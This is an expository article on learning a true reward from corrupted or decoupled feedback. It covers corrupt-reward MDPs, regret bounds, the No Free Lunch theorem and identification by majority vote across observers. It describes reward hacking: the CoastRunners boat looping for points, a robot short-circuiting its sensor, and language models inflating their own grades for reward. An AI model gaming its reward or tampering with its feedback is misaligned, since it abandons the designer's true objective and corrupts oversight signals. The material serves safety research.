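# Learning a reward function from corrupted or decoupled feedback: when the true reward can be recovered, and what regret follows

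## True reward, observed reward and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that rates how well it is doing. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the usual aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action.

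Textbook theory assumes that the agent receives the reward its designer wants maximised. A smaller body of work drops that assumption and studies when an agent with faulty or incomplete feedback can still work out the intended reward, and how much of it the agent loses when it can't.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish fast and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept doing this even as it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, and it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Here the state is the position of the boat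 and everything around it, the actions are steering moves, the points are the *observed reward*, and finishing well is the *true reward*.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. The robot's designers may have measured the right thing with a sensor that failed, whereas the boat's scoring worked as built but measured the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues treat both faults as one problem, along with agents that hijack their own reward channel and agents that misread a human supervisor. In each case, the reward $\hat{R}$ that the agent receives differs from the reward $R$ that the designer wants, and the agent sees only $\hat{R}$.

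### The corrupt reward MDP

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), is an ordinary MDP with one added part. It has finitely many states and actions, transition probabilities, and a true reward function $R$ that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The added part is a corruption function $c$, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward:

$$\hat{R}(s) = c_s(R(s)).$$

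In the shower, $c_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a room where the sensor works, $c_s$ returns the true reward unchanged. For the boat, $c$ raises the reward on the lagoon loop and leaves it unchanged on most of the course. The agent experiences states, actions and observed rewards, but the designer judges the agent by $R$.

Attaching rewards to states rather than to actions loses little generality, because a larger set of states can also record the last action. Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the corruption depends only on the state and its true reward, so it is the same on every visit. The second is that the agent always knows which state it is in, even when the observed reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues leave hidden states and corruption that changes over time as open questions.

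The agent does not know the transition probabilities, $R$ or $c$. It knows at most a *class* of CRMDPs, a set of possible combinations of the three that includes the actual environment. The choice of class determines what the agent may assume about corruption.

### Why systematic corruption is harder than noise

Reinforcement learning works well with a noisy reward signal. If a sensor adds random errors that average to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then the mean of 100 readings is typically off by about 0.05 and the mean of 10,000 readings by about 0.005. But the shower sensor wrongly reads 1 on every visit, so the mean stays at 1 however many readings the robot takes.

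The agent's own choices make this worse, because an agent that seeks high observed reward will end up in the states where observed reward is too high. A rare error can therefore dominate its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one goal tile worth 0.9 a step, one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and empty tiles worth 0.1. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the agent's observed reward was 0.923 a step and its true reward was 0.0085. With four goal tiles, the true reward was still only about 0.009. These results show that a million steps of experience did not correct the problem in this grid, but they don't indicate how often such failures happen, because the grid was designed to fool the agent.

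*Reward hacking* is the common name for this failure. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines it as a change of policy that raises the expected observed return and lowers the expected true return. Moving from the goal tile to the corrupt tile is an example, since the observed reward rises from 0.9 to 1 while the true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.

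### Regret

An agent's *regret* is the true reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for the actual environment. Write $G_T(\mu,\pi)$ for the expected total of true reward that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$ over $T$ steps. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,T) = \max_{\pi'} G_T(\mu,\pi') - G_T(\mu,\pi).$$

The comparison is a harsh one, because the best policy $\pi'$ starts out fitted to $\mu$ and the agent has to learn. For a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments, the *worst-case regret* is the largest regret that the policy suffers in any member:

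$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,T) = \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,T).$$

Regret is *linear* when it grows in proportion to $T$, so the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step. It is *sublinear*, written $o(T)$, when the average loss per step tends to zero.

A robot in a two-room house chooses at each step which room to be in. The kitchen gives a true reward of 0.8 per step, and its sensor reads 0.8. The shower gives a true reward of 0, but its sensor reads 1. A robot that maximises observed reward stays in the shower and loses 0.8 per step, so its regret is linear, reaching 800 after 1,000 steps and 800,000 after a million. A warier robot might visit the shower only $\sqrt{T}$ times by step $T$. After 10,000 steps it has made 100 visits and lost 80, or 0.008 per step. After a million steps it has made 1,000 visits and lost 800, or 0.0008 per step. Its regret is sublinear,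 even though it never stops losing reward.

When the observed rewards are the true rewards, an agent can achieve sublinear regret without being told anything in advance. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes UCRL2, an algorithm that tries whatever might still prove good and has sublinear regret in any MDP where every state is reachable from every other. Learning in an unknown environment therefore does not always lead to linear regret.

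The wary robot was right to distrust the shower, though its readings gave no evidence for that distrust. Suppose the class also contains a house where the shower sensor works and the shower's true reward is 1. The readings are 0.8 and 1 in both houses, so the robot behaves the same way in both and spends the same expected share $p$ of its time in the shower. It loses $0.8p$ a step if the sensor is broken and $0.2(1-p)$ if the sensor works.

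| Share of time in the shower | Loss per step, broken sensor | Loss per step, working sensor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One fifth | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

One fifth is the best available choice, but regret still grows linearly. Better exploration doesn't help because there is nothing more to learn.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies bandits, which are decision problems with a single state and several actions, and counts regret in the corrupted rewards instead of the true ones. This suits some of the paper's cases, such as a good restaurant where building work next door spoils the meal, because the diner's experience is actually worse. In the broken shower example, however, it absurdly gives no regret to a robot that never leaves the shower. *Stochastic Linear Bandits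 Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts regret in true reward and mentions the other convention as an alternative. If the largest change that corruption makes to any action's reward at each step, summed over the whole run, is at most $C$, the two counts differ by at most $2C$, which is minor when $C$ is small. In a CRMDP, the corruption recurs on every visit to a corrupt state, so the difference can grow with $T$.

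### Identifiability

The robot loses so much reward because the two houses look alike. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. It treats a source of feedback as a function $f$ from reward functions to data, and assumes unlimited data. Two reward functions are indistinguishable when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. A reward function is *identifiable* when no other reward function in the assumed class could produce the same data.

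With corruption, the data depend on $c$ as well as $R$, so the test applies to pairs. $R$ is identifiable if every pair $(R', c')$ in the class that yields the same observations as $(R, c)$ has $R' = R$. $R$ is not identifiable in the two-room house, because a shower worth 0 with a broken sensor gives the same readings as a shower worth 1 with a working sensor.

The same problem arises with other forms of feedback. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a one-state example in which the learner observes an expert's choices rather than rewards. The recorded choices show the expert picking the best action 80 percent of the time. The expert may always pick the best action but have 20 percent of its choices recorded wrongly, or it may err 20 percent of the time and be recorded accurately. A learner that doesn't know the corruption rate cannot tell from the observations which is true.

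### Three things an agent might aim for

The most demanding aim is to recover the exact value of $R$ in every state, which is often unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about $R$ does no harm when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result when used.

Hence a weaker aim, to recover $R$ up to changes that leave the best policy the same. Doubling every reward is such a change. A less obvious one is *potential shaping*. Let rewards depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, let a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 make later rewards count for less, and pick any function $\Phi$ of the state. The shaped reward is

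$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When the extra terms are added up along any path, with the usual discounting, each $\Phi(s')$ cancels against the next step's $-\Phi(s)$, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The points in CoastRunners lack this form, because the boat can collect them again on every lap of the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) later wrote that rewarding the boat for hitting blocks changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

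For some kinds of feedback, only the weaker aim is achievable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this result for an agent that learns by watching an expert. Under a standard model of how experts choose, the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping, however much behaviour the agent sees. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward under which the players would behave in approximately the same way, rather than the exact reward.

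Two reward functions that have the same best policy in one environment may have different best policies in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can be equivalent under one set of transition probabilities and differ by any amount under another, wherever the two sets differ. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, as theirs do. Even so, someone who wants to reuse a learned reward in another environment has a reason to want more from it than the right best policy in the original one.

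The third aim, low regret, can sometimes be achieved without the other two. Suppose the robot knows that the kitchen's reward is 0.8 and the shower's is at most 0.5. It can stay in the kitchen with no regret and never learn the shower's exact reward. Or suppose the kitchen's reward is 0.80 and the shower's is either 0.79 or 0.81. The robot may never discover the best policy, but it loses at most 0.01 per step by picking either room. That is technically linear regret, but a designer might well accept it. Conversely, knowing $R$ leads to sublinear regret only if the agent can also learn, without falling into a trap, how its actions change its state.

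### Feedback about something else, and feedback at another time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state only while in it, so the only evidence about the shower comes from the shower's own broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when the agent can receive it in one state about the value of another. Formally, in state $s$ the agent sees a pair $(s', \hat{R}_s(s'))$, where $s'$ is a state picked at random and $\hat{R}_s(s')$ is the reward $s'$ appears to have when observed from $s$. If nothing about $s'$ is visible from $s$, then $\hat{R}_s(s')$ is blank, written #. The ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which $\hat{R}_s(s')$ is blank whenever $s' \neq s$.

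A two-state example shows the benefit of decoupled feedback. Each state has a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent, which observes each state's reward only from that state, reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), or (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. If each state instead gives a reading for both states, and both readings are (0, 1), then the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. How much can be checked this way depends on which states' rewards can be observed from which other states.

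Decoupling can also apply to actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent takes one action and asks a supervisor to rate another, the *query*, which it draws independently from the same policy. This is meant to stop an action that tampers with the feedback from inflating its own rating.

Feedback can be separate from the step it concerns in another sense, by arriving late or as a total. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds to regret when rewards follow fixed probabilities and multiplies it when an adversary picks them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), the agent sees only the sum of rewards for each episode, a run of fixed length. The individual rewards cannot generally be recovered from one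 sum, yet the regret of the paper's algorithms grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) achieves sublinear regret from one good-or-bad label per episode, given a model of how the labels arise.

None of this provides an independent source of information about the true reward. A five-minute-old reading from the broken shower sensor is just as wrong when the robot receives it in the kitchen. If a person in the kitchen instead tells the robot what showering is worth, the feedback is decoupled, because it doesn't depend on the sensor.

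### Restrictions on corruption

Because unrestricted corruption defeats every agent in the worst case, all positive results assume some restriction on it. Some restrict where corruption occurs. Everitt and colleagues assume a set of safe states and at most $q$ corrupt states among the rest. Others restrict the amount, as Lykouris and colleagues do by capping total corruption over all steps at a budget $C$. Others restrict its form. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) uses a table of the probabilities that one reward turns into another, and an agent that knows the table can construct an unbiased estimate of the true reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends such tables to continuous rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead assumes that observed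 and true reward correlate under some reference policy. Everitt and colleagues also considered requiring $\hat{R}$ to stay close to $R$, but rejected this restriction because the boat and shower examples both violate it.

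## Why unrestricted corruption leaves the reward unknowable

The robot in the two-room house loses reward because its readings fit two possible houses, each with a different best behaviour. If the class of environments allows every possible corruption, every environment has a counterpart with identical readings and opposite true rewards. Everitt and colleagues use these pairs to derive a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every agent.

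### The No Free Lunch theorem

Let rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and let the class $\mathcal{M}$ contain every true reward function and every corruption function with those values. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every number of steps $T$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,T) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi',T).$$

In words, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer.

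To prove it, take any environment $\mu$ with true reward $R$ and corruption function $c$. Its twin $\mu^-$ has the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but its true rewards are reversed and its corruption function undoes the reversal:

$$R^-(s) = 1 - R(s), \qquad c^-_s(x) = c_s(1-x).$$

The class contains all such functions, so it contains the twin. The rewards need to be evenly spaced only so that $1-x$ is an allowed reward whenever $x$ is.

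The reading in state $s$ of the twin is $c^-_s(1-R(s)) = c_s(R(s))$, which is also the reading in $\mu$. The agent therefore sees the same histories with the same probabilities in both environments, and behaves the same way in both. But the two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, so

$$G_T(\mu,\pi) + G_T(\mu^-,\pi) = T.$$

Let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can collect in $\mu$. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in the twin, where it collects $T-m$. The regret of $\pi$ is then $M - G_T(\mu,\pi)$ in $\mu$, and in the twin it is

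$$(T-m) - (T - G_T(\mu,\pi)) = G_T(\mu,\pi) - m.$$

These two regrets add up to $M-m$ for any policy $\pi$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. We choose $\mu$ to be the environment where $M-m$ is largest. No policy's regret exceeds this maximum of $M-m$ in any environment in the class, which completes the proof.

The twin of the robot's house has the same reward readings, 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, but the true reward is 0.2 instead of 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 instead of 0 in the shower.

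| Share of time in the shower | Loss per step, original house | Loss per step, twin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The robot can't reduce its worst-case regret below 0.4 per step. The full class also contains a house where the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0, along with its twin. That pair raises the lowest achievable worst-case regret to 0.5 per step, or 500 over 1,000 steps.

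The theorem holds however intelligent the agent is and however much computing power it has, even if it knows all the transition probabilities. It also holds for every $T$, so a longer run doesn't help. But the bound is relative to the largest possible regret. When the agent's actions don't affect the true reward, that regret is zero, so the bound is zero too. If the agent can settle in either a good state or a bad one, the largest possible regret grows in proportion to $T$, and so does every policy's worst-case regret.

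Decoupled feedback, which tells an agent about states other than the one it is in, isn't enough on its own to reveal the true reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem still applies, because the agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

### Can any agent beat a random one?

Everitt and colleagues prove something slightly different from their summary of the theorem, in which they say that, without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". Whether that claim is true depends on the comparison.

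A policy's total rewards in $\mu$ and $\mu^-$ add up to $T$, so every policy averages half a point per step over each pair of twins. If the twins are equally likely, a careful agent, a random agent and an agent that deliberately picks the lowest readings all have the same expected reward.

If the agent can move freely among $n$ states, no agent has a better worst case than one that picks *states* uniformly at random. The theorem doesn't establish this, but a short argument does. Under unrestricted corruption any true rewards can lie behind any readings, so the readings carry no information about $R$. Some state gets at most $1/n$ of the agent's time. If that state is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, the agent loses at least $1-1/n$ a step on average, and the random agent never loses more than that. The theorem's bound of one half equals this limit for two states but understates it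 for more than two. For ten states the limit is 0.9.

The claim fails if the random agent picks *actions* uniformly. Everitt and colleagues describe, for a different purpose, an environment with two states and many actions, only one of which leads to the first state. With 100 actions, an agent that picks actions at random spends 1 percent of its time in the first state, and loses 0.99 a step if that state has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. An agent that spends equal time in both states never loses more than 0.5 a step.

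The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers the whole class of problems. An agent that trusts its reward readings still does better than a random one wherever those readings are right.

### Limited corruption in an easy environment

The twin houses in the proof differ so much that if every sensor in one is accurate, every sensor in the other is wrong, except in rooms whose true reward is exactly one half. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because a class with all corruption functions assumes no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore add two assumptions that a designer might find more realistic, or that at least make the agent's task easier.

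The *limited corruption* assumption is that the observed reward always equals the true reward in a set of safe states, which may be empty, and that at most $q$ of the other states, called *risky*, are corrupt. A safe state might be the laboratory, where the robot's makers have checked the sensor. The agent knows which states are safe, but not which risky states are corrupt.

The *easy environment* assumption has three parts:

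- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so there are no traps.
- In every state, some action lets the agent stay there.
- For every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$.

The last condition makes good states plentiful. When the $N$ risky states are sorted by increasing reward, their rewards must be at least $1/N$, $2/N$ and so on up to 1, so at least half of them must be worth 0.5 or more. This excludes an environment where the only valuable state is corrupt and has a reading of 0, like all the worthless states around it. Any agent would fail there, so the result would reveal little about how it handles corruption.

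Everitt and colleagues admit that assuming an agent can stay in its current state is unrealistic outside bandits and toy problems. This assumption does not weaken their negative result, because an agent that fails under such favourable conditions has no guarantee of succeeding under harder ones.

### Two agents that still fail

They then consider two idealised agents. Each begins with a *prior*, which gives every environment in the class a probability above zero, and updates that prior as it makes observations. The *RL agent* chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The *CR agent* (for corrupt reward) chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence. If both agents have reason to think that the shower sensor is broken, the CR agent stays out of the shower and the RL agent goes in anyway.

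These agents usually require too much computation to implement exactly, but tabular Q-learning converges to the RL agent's behaviour in simple settings.

One would expect the CR agent to do much better. But for every $q$ of at least 2, there is a class that satisfies both assumptions in which each agent's average regret per step tends to

$$1 - \frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of risky states. In this class every true reward lies between $1/N$ and 1, so no agent could do worse. (The shorter conference paper by Everitt and colleagues has the number of all states in place of $N$, but the proof in the longer version uses only the risky ones.)

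In an example of the construction with four risky states, the agent can enter any of them in one step. After visiting them all, it has readings of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for $s_1$ to $s_4$, and it knows that at most two are wrong. Whichever state it then settles in, some environment in the class has exactly these readings but makes that state worth only 0.25 and another worth 1.

| Favourite state | True rewards of $s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4$ | Corrupt states | Loss per step |
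|---|---|---|---|
| $s_4$ | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | $s_1$ and $s_4$ | 0.75 |
| $s_3$ | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1 | $s_1$ and $s_3$ | 0.75 |
| $s_2$ | 1, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 0.75 |
| $s_1$ | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | none | 0.75 |

To build each of the first three rows, we start from the readings, swap the favourite's value with the lowest one, and then raise the other state's reward to 1. Neither step reduces the number of states with a high reward, so the new environment is still easy. If the favourite already has the lowest reading, the true rewards can equal the readings.

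One corrupt state would not be enough with these readings. If only $s_4$ were corrupt, with a true reward of 0.25, no state would have a true reward of 1, which the third condition forbids. Corrupting $s_1$ as well satisfies the condition, because $s_1$ then has a true reward of 1 despite having the lowest reading.

For the RL agent, Everitt and colleagues restrict the class so that only one state has an observed reward of 1. The agent then always prefers that state, whatever its prior.

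With 100 risky states, the agent can lose 0.99 per step even when 98 of the sensors are accurate. An agent that picks a risky state at random and stays there has an expected loss of at most 0.495 per step, because the true rewards average at least 0.505. This is half the worst-case loss of the two Bayesian agents. Quantilisation exploits this advantage by choosing at random among states with high readings.

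### The condition on the prior

The result for the CR agent also requires that, in some environment in the class, one state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has seen every reading. Otherwise the agent might be indifferent between several states, and the proof relies on it preferring a single one.

Everitt and colleagues show that this condition is weak. Unless the class is trivial, almost all priors satisfy it, in the sense that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of priors. The exceptions include some very uniform priors. An agent with such a prior might spread its time over many states, but only because it treats those states as equally good.

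The theorem concerns the agent's worst case, but the CR agent maximises its *expected* true reward. Suppose it sees the four readings above and believes there is a 90 percent chance that all of them are true and a 10 percent chance that $s_1$ and $s_4$ are corrupt, as in the table's first row. It goes to $s_4$ and expects to lose 0.075 a step. No other policy has a lower expected loss given those beliefs, so the agent's choice is correct if those beliefs are well founded.

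But experience can't improve those beliefs. Both environments produce the same readings on every visit, so after a million steps the odds are still nine to one. In an ordinary learning problem, a poor prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but here the agent's success always depends on the prior its designer chose.

How much weight to give the worst case depends on where corruption is likely to occur. If two of 100 states were corrupt at random, an agent that chose its state independently of the corruption would have a 2 percent chance of being in one of them. But an agent that looks for high readings doesn't choose independently. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the match between corrupt and preferred states in the boat and shower examples would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

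### When observed reward works as evidence

One reason to treat reward as evidence is that it reduces the incentive to tamper with the sensor. An agent that maximises its readings has that incentive, whereas the CR agent gains nothing from a high reading that it knows to be false. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which a reward maximiser earns more by manipulating the measurement than by doing the task. In its experiments, language models inflated their own grades when those grades determined their reward.

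The CR agent has the better goal, but it still needs information that distinguishes the environments it might be in. One source is exact knowledge of the corruption. If the robot knows that a sensor always reports half the true reward, it can double each reading to recover the true reward. Everitt and colleagues set such cases aside for this reason. But the knowledge helps only if different true rewards produce different readings. A robot that knows its shower sensor always reads 1 can ignore the sensor, but it still doesn't know the true reward for showering.

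The agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. If enough of them give readings of the shower's reward, the agent can cross-check those readings, and under suitable conditions the CR agent then has sublinear regret. Replacing the sensor with human demonstrations isn't enough by itself, because a corresponding impossibility result applies when the agent misperceives what the person does.

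A looser connection, such as a correlation between observed and true reward under a reference policy, gives a weaker guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* discusses an earlier method that keeps the agent close to that policy and has a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The method's guarantee is weak if an adversary chooses the observed reward.

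### How much must the observed reward reveal?

The No Free Lunch theorem describes an observed reward with no dependable connection to the true one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward it would need to contain. In their model, a very capable agent knows its environment and maximises a proxy reward over outcomes, and its performance counts as catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold $v$. They assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. A safe proxy must then carry at least

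$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The number $\varepsilon$ is the average true reward from maximising the best proxy that contains no information, plus half a standard deviation.

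With $v = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure, millions or billions of terabytes, by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify. For the bracket itself to be that large, safe outcomes must be extraordinarily rare. They may be that rare when an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, as in the paper's example of a coding agent, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The independence assumption also prevents the agent from learning about one outcome from another. A second theorem lets groups of outcomes share exactly the same reward, but Marklund and colleagues leave subtler kinds of similarity to future work.

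Their model also shows how an agent can do much worse than a random one. An untrained robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get it.

Researchers have also studied when a designer can rule out reward hacking entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems on this question from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues. Two rewards are *unhackable* if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the agent's policies include every small adjustment around some policy, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. If the agent has only finitely many policies, then under a mild condition there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.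 The first theorem is stricter than a regret bound because even a negligible loss of true reward counts as hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of incentives, arguing that agents shift effort towards whatever the evaluation measures when the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation.

The pairing argument also applies to comparisons, where a person says which of two actions is better. Gaikwad (2025), in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two worlds that disagree about the better action in certain situations, and derives a lower bound on the loss that shrinks as the agent asks more questions. But the paper's stated rule for labels seems to imply that if there are two actions and their order is reversed between the worlds, no number of questions can separate the worlds.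 The labels favour the better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other, so the same action is favoured with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in both, and the labels are identically distributed. The paper's proposed remedy, an oracle that flags the situations with biased labels, wouldn't help either. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a similar result for an observer who sees only an agent's actions. A biased agent in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased agent in another, however long the observer watches.

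The impossibility weakens when corruption is occasional. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) studies a sensor that gives a fixed false value with probability $\varepsilon$ on each visit. If the true reward is 0.2, the false value is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the average reading is 0.28, and a standard algorithm for estimating long-run reward converges to the wrong answer. A better algorithm can reduce the error but not always remove it. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two MDPs with indistinguishable readings whose optimal long-run values differ by an amount of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ measures the ordinary noise in the rewards and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This gap shrinks to zero as corruption becomes rarer. Without ordinary noise, the median reading would eventually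 recover the true reward, because most readings would be accurate. The median does not help in a corrupt state of a CRMDP, where every reading is wrong.

Some environments protect even a learner that takes no precautions. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who wants the agent to follow a particular policy and whose total corruption must grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The attack that needs the least corruption leaves the rewards along the target policy unchanged and makes every alternative look worse. In their model, rewards are linear in features that different actions can share, so lowering the reward of one action may also lower the reward of the target policy. They give a test for whether the attack is possible. Where it isn't, the attacker needs total corruption that grows in proportion to the number of episodes,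 as corruption from a permanently faulty sensor can.

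## When cross-checked feedback identifies the reward

A robot that receives readings of the shower's reward while in other rooms can check the shower's own sensor against them. Everitt and colleagues prove that such comparisons recover the true reward exactly if the agent can see each state's reward from enough places and few places are corrupt.

### The observation graph

In a CRMDP with decoupled feedback, the *observation graph* has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever $\hat{R}_s(s')$, the reading for $s'$ that the agent gets in $s$, isn't blank. The arrow means that the agent can learn about $s'$ while it is in $s$, whether or not it can move from one to the other. The states with arrows into $s'$ are its *observers*:

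$$O(s') = \{s : \hat{R}_s(s') \neq \#\}.$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has one arrow, which leads back to itself. Everitt and colleagues describe other kinds of feedback with richer graphs. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any state wherever it can hear a story, so each state may have many observers. People could occasionally give an agent careful evaluations of situations in a laboratory, which would then be a safe observer of every state they evaluate there. Demonstrations fall in between, because a person's choice mostly reveals the relative value of states a few steps away.

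The limited corruption assumption still applies, but a state now counts as corrupt if the agent gets any wrong reading while in it, whichever state that reading is about. A blank doesn't count as a wrong reading. If the robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower, the shower is corrupt even if people in the kitchen accurately describe showering. As before, safe states are never corrupt and at most $q$ of the risky states are.

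### The identification theorem

Suppose that corruption is limited in this way and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. Suppose also that every state $s'$ has either

- a safe observer, or
- more than $2q$ observers.

Then some policy learns the whole true reward function $R$ in a finite expected number of steps.

The proof uses a majority vote. If $s'$ has a safe observer, the agent can believe the reading it gets there. Otherwise $s'$ has more than $2q$ observers and at most $q$ of them are corrupt, so more than $q$ give the true reading, $R(s')$. Only corrupt observers can give a false value, so $R(s')$ is the only value with more than $q$ votes. To collect the votes, the agent has to visit every observer and stay or return until it has seen each of the readings available there. Even random wandering achieves this in finite expected time, though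 that time may be very long.

Suppose at most one room in the robot's house is corrupt. In the shower, the robot reads a reward of 1 for showering, but people in the kitchen and the hall both tell it that showering is worth 0. If the true reward were 1, the kitchen and the hall would both be corrupt, but at most one room can be, so the true reward is 0.

The proof also gives a stopping rule. Once more than $q$ observers report the same value, that value must be true, because at least one of those observers is accurate. In the house example, the robot could have stopped after the kitchen and the hall, without entering the shower.

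### Why $2q$ observers are not enough

Now suppose that up to two rooms may be corrupt and that the robot gets readings of the shower's reward in exactly four.

| Where the robot is | Reading for the shower | If the shower is worth 0 | If the shower is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | accurate | corrupt |
| Hall | 0 | accurate | corrupt |
| Bedroom | 1 | corrupt | accurate |
| Shower | 1 | corrupt | accurate |

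Each explanation requires two corrupt rooms, so the robot can't rule out either, however often it goes round the house. The same construction works for any $q \geq 1$. If $q$ of the $2q$ observers are accurate and the other $q$ all give the same false value, two rewards fit the data equally well. This is the twin argument behind the No Free Lunch theorem, applied to a single state.

The tie depends on the corrupt observers agreeing. If the bedroom's reading were 0.5 instead of 1, a shower worth 0 would still require two corrupt rooms, but a shower worth 0.5 or 1 would require three. The robot could then conclude that the shower is worth 0. Some accidental faults, however, reliably produce the same wrong number. For example, a short-circuited sensor that reads the maximum gives a 1 wherever the short circuit happens.

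### The exact condition

The tie shows that the theorem fails if we replace "more than $2q$" with "at least $2q$". It doesn't show whether every state needs more than $2q$ observers. Everitt and colleagues prove only that their condition is sufficient, but a similar short argument gives one that is both necessary and sufficient.

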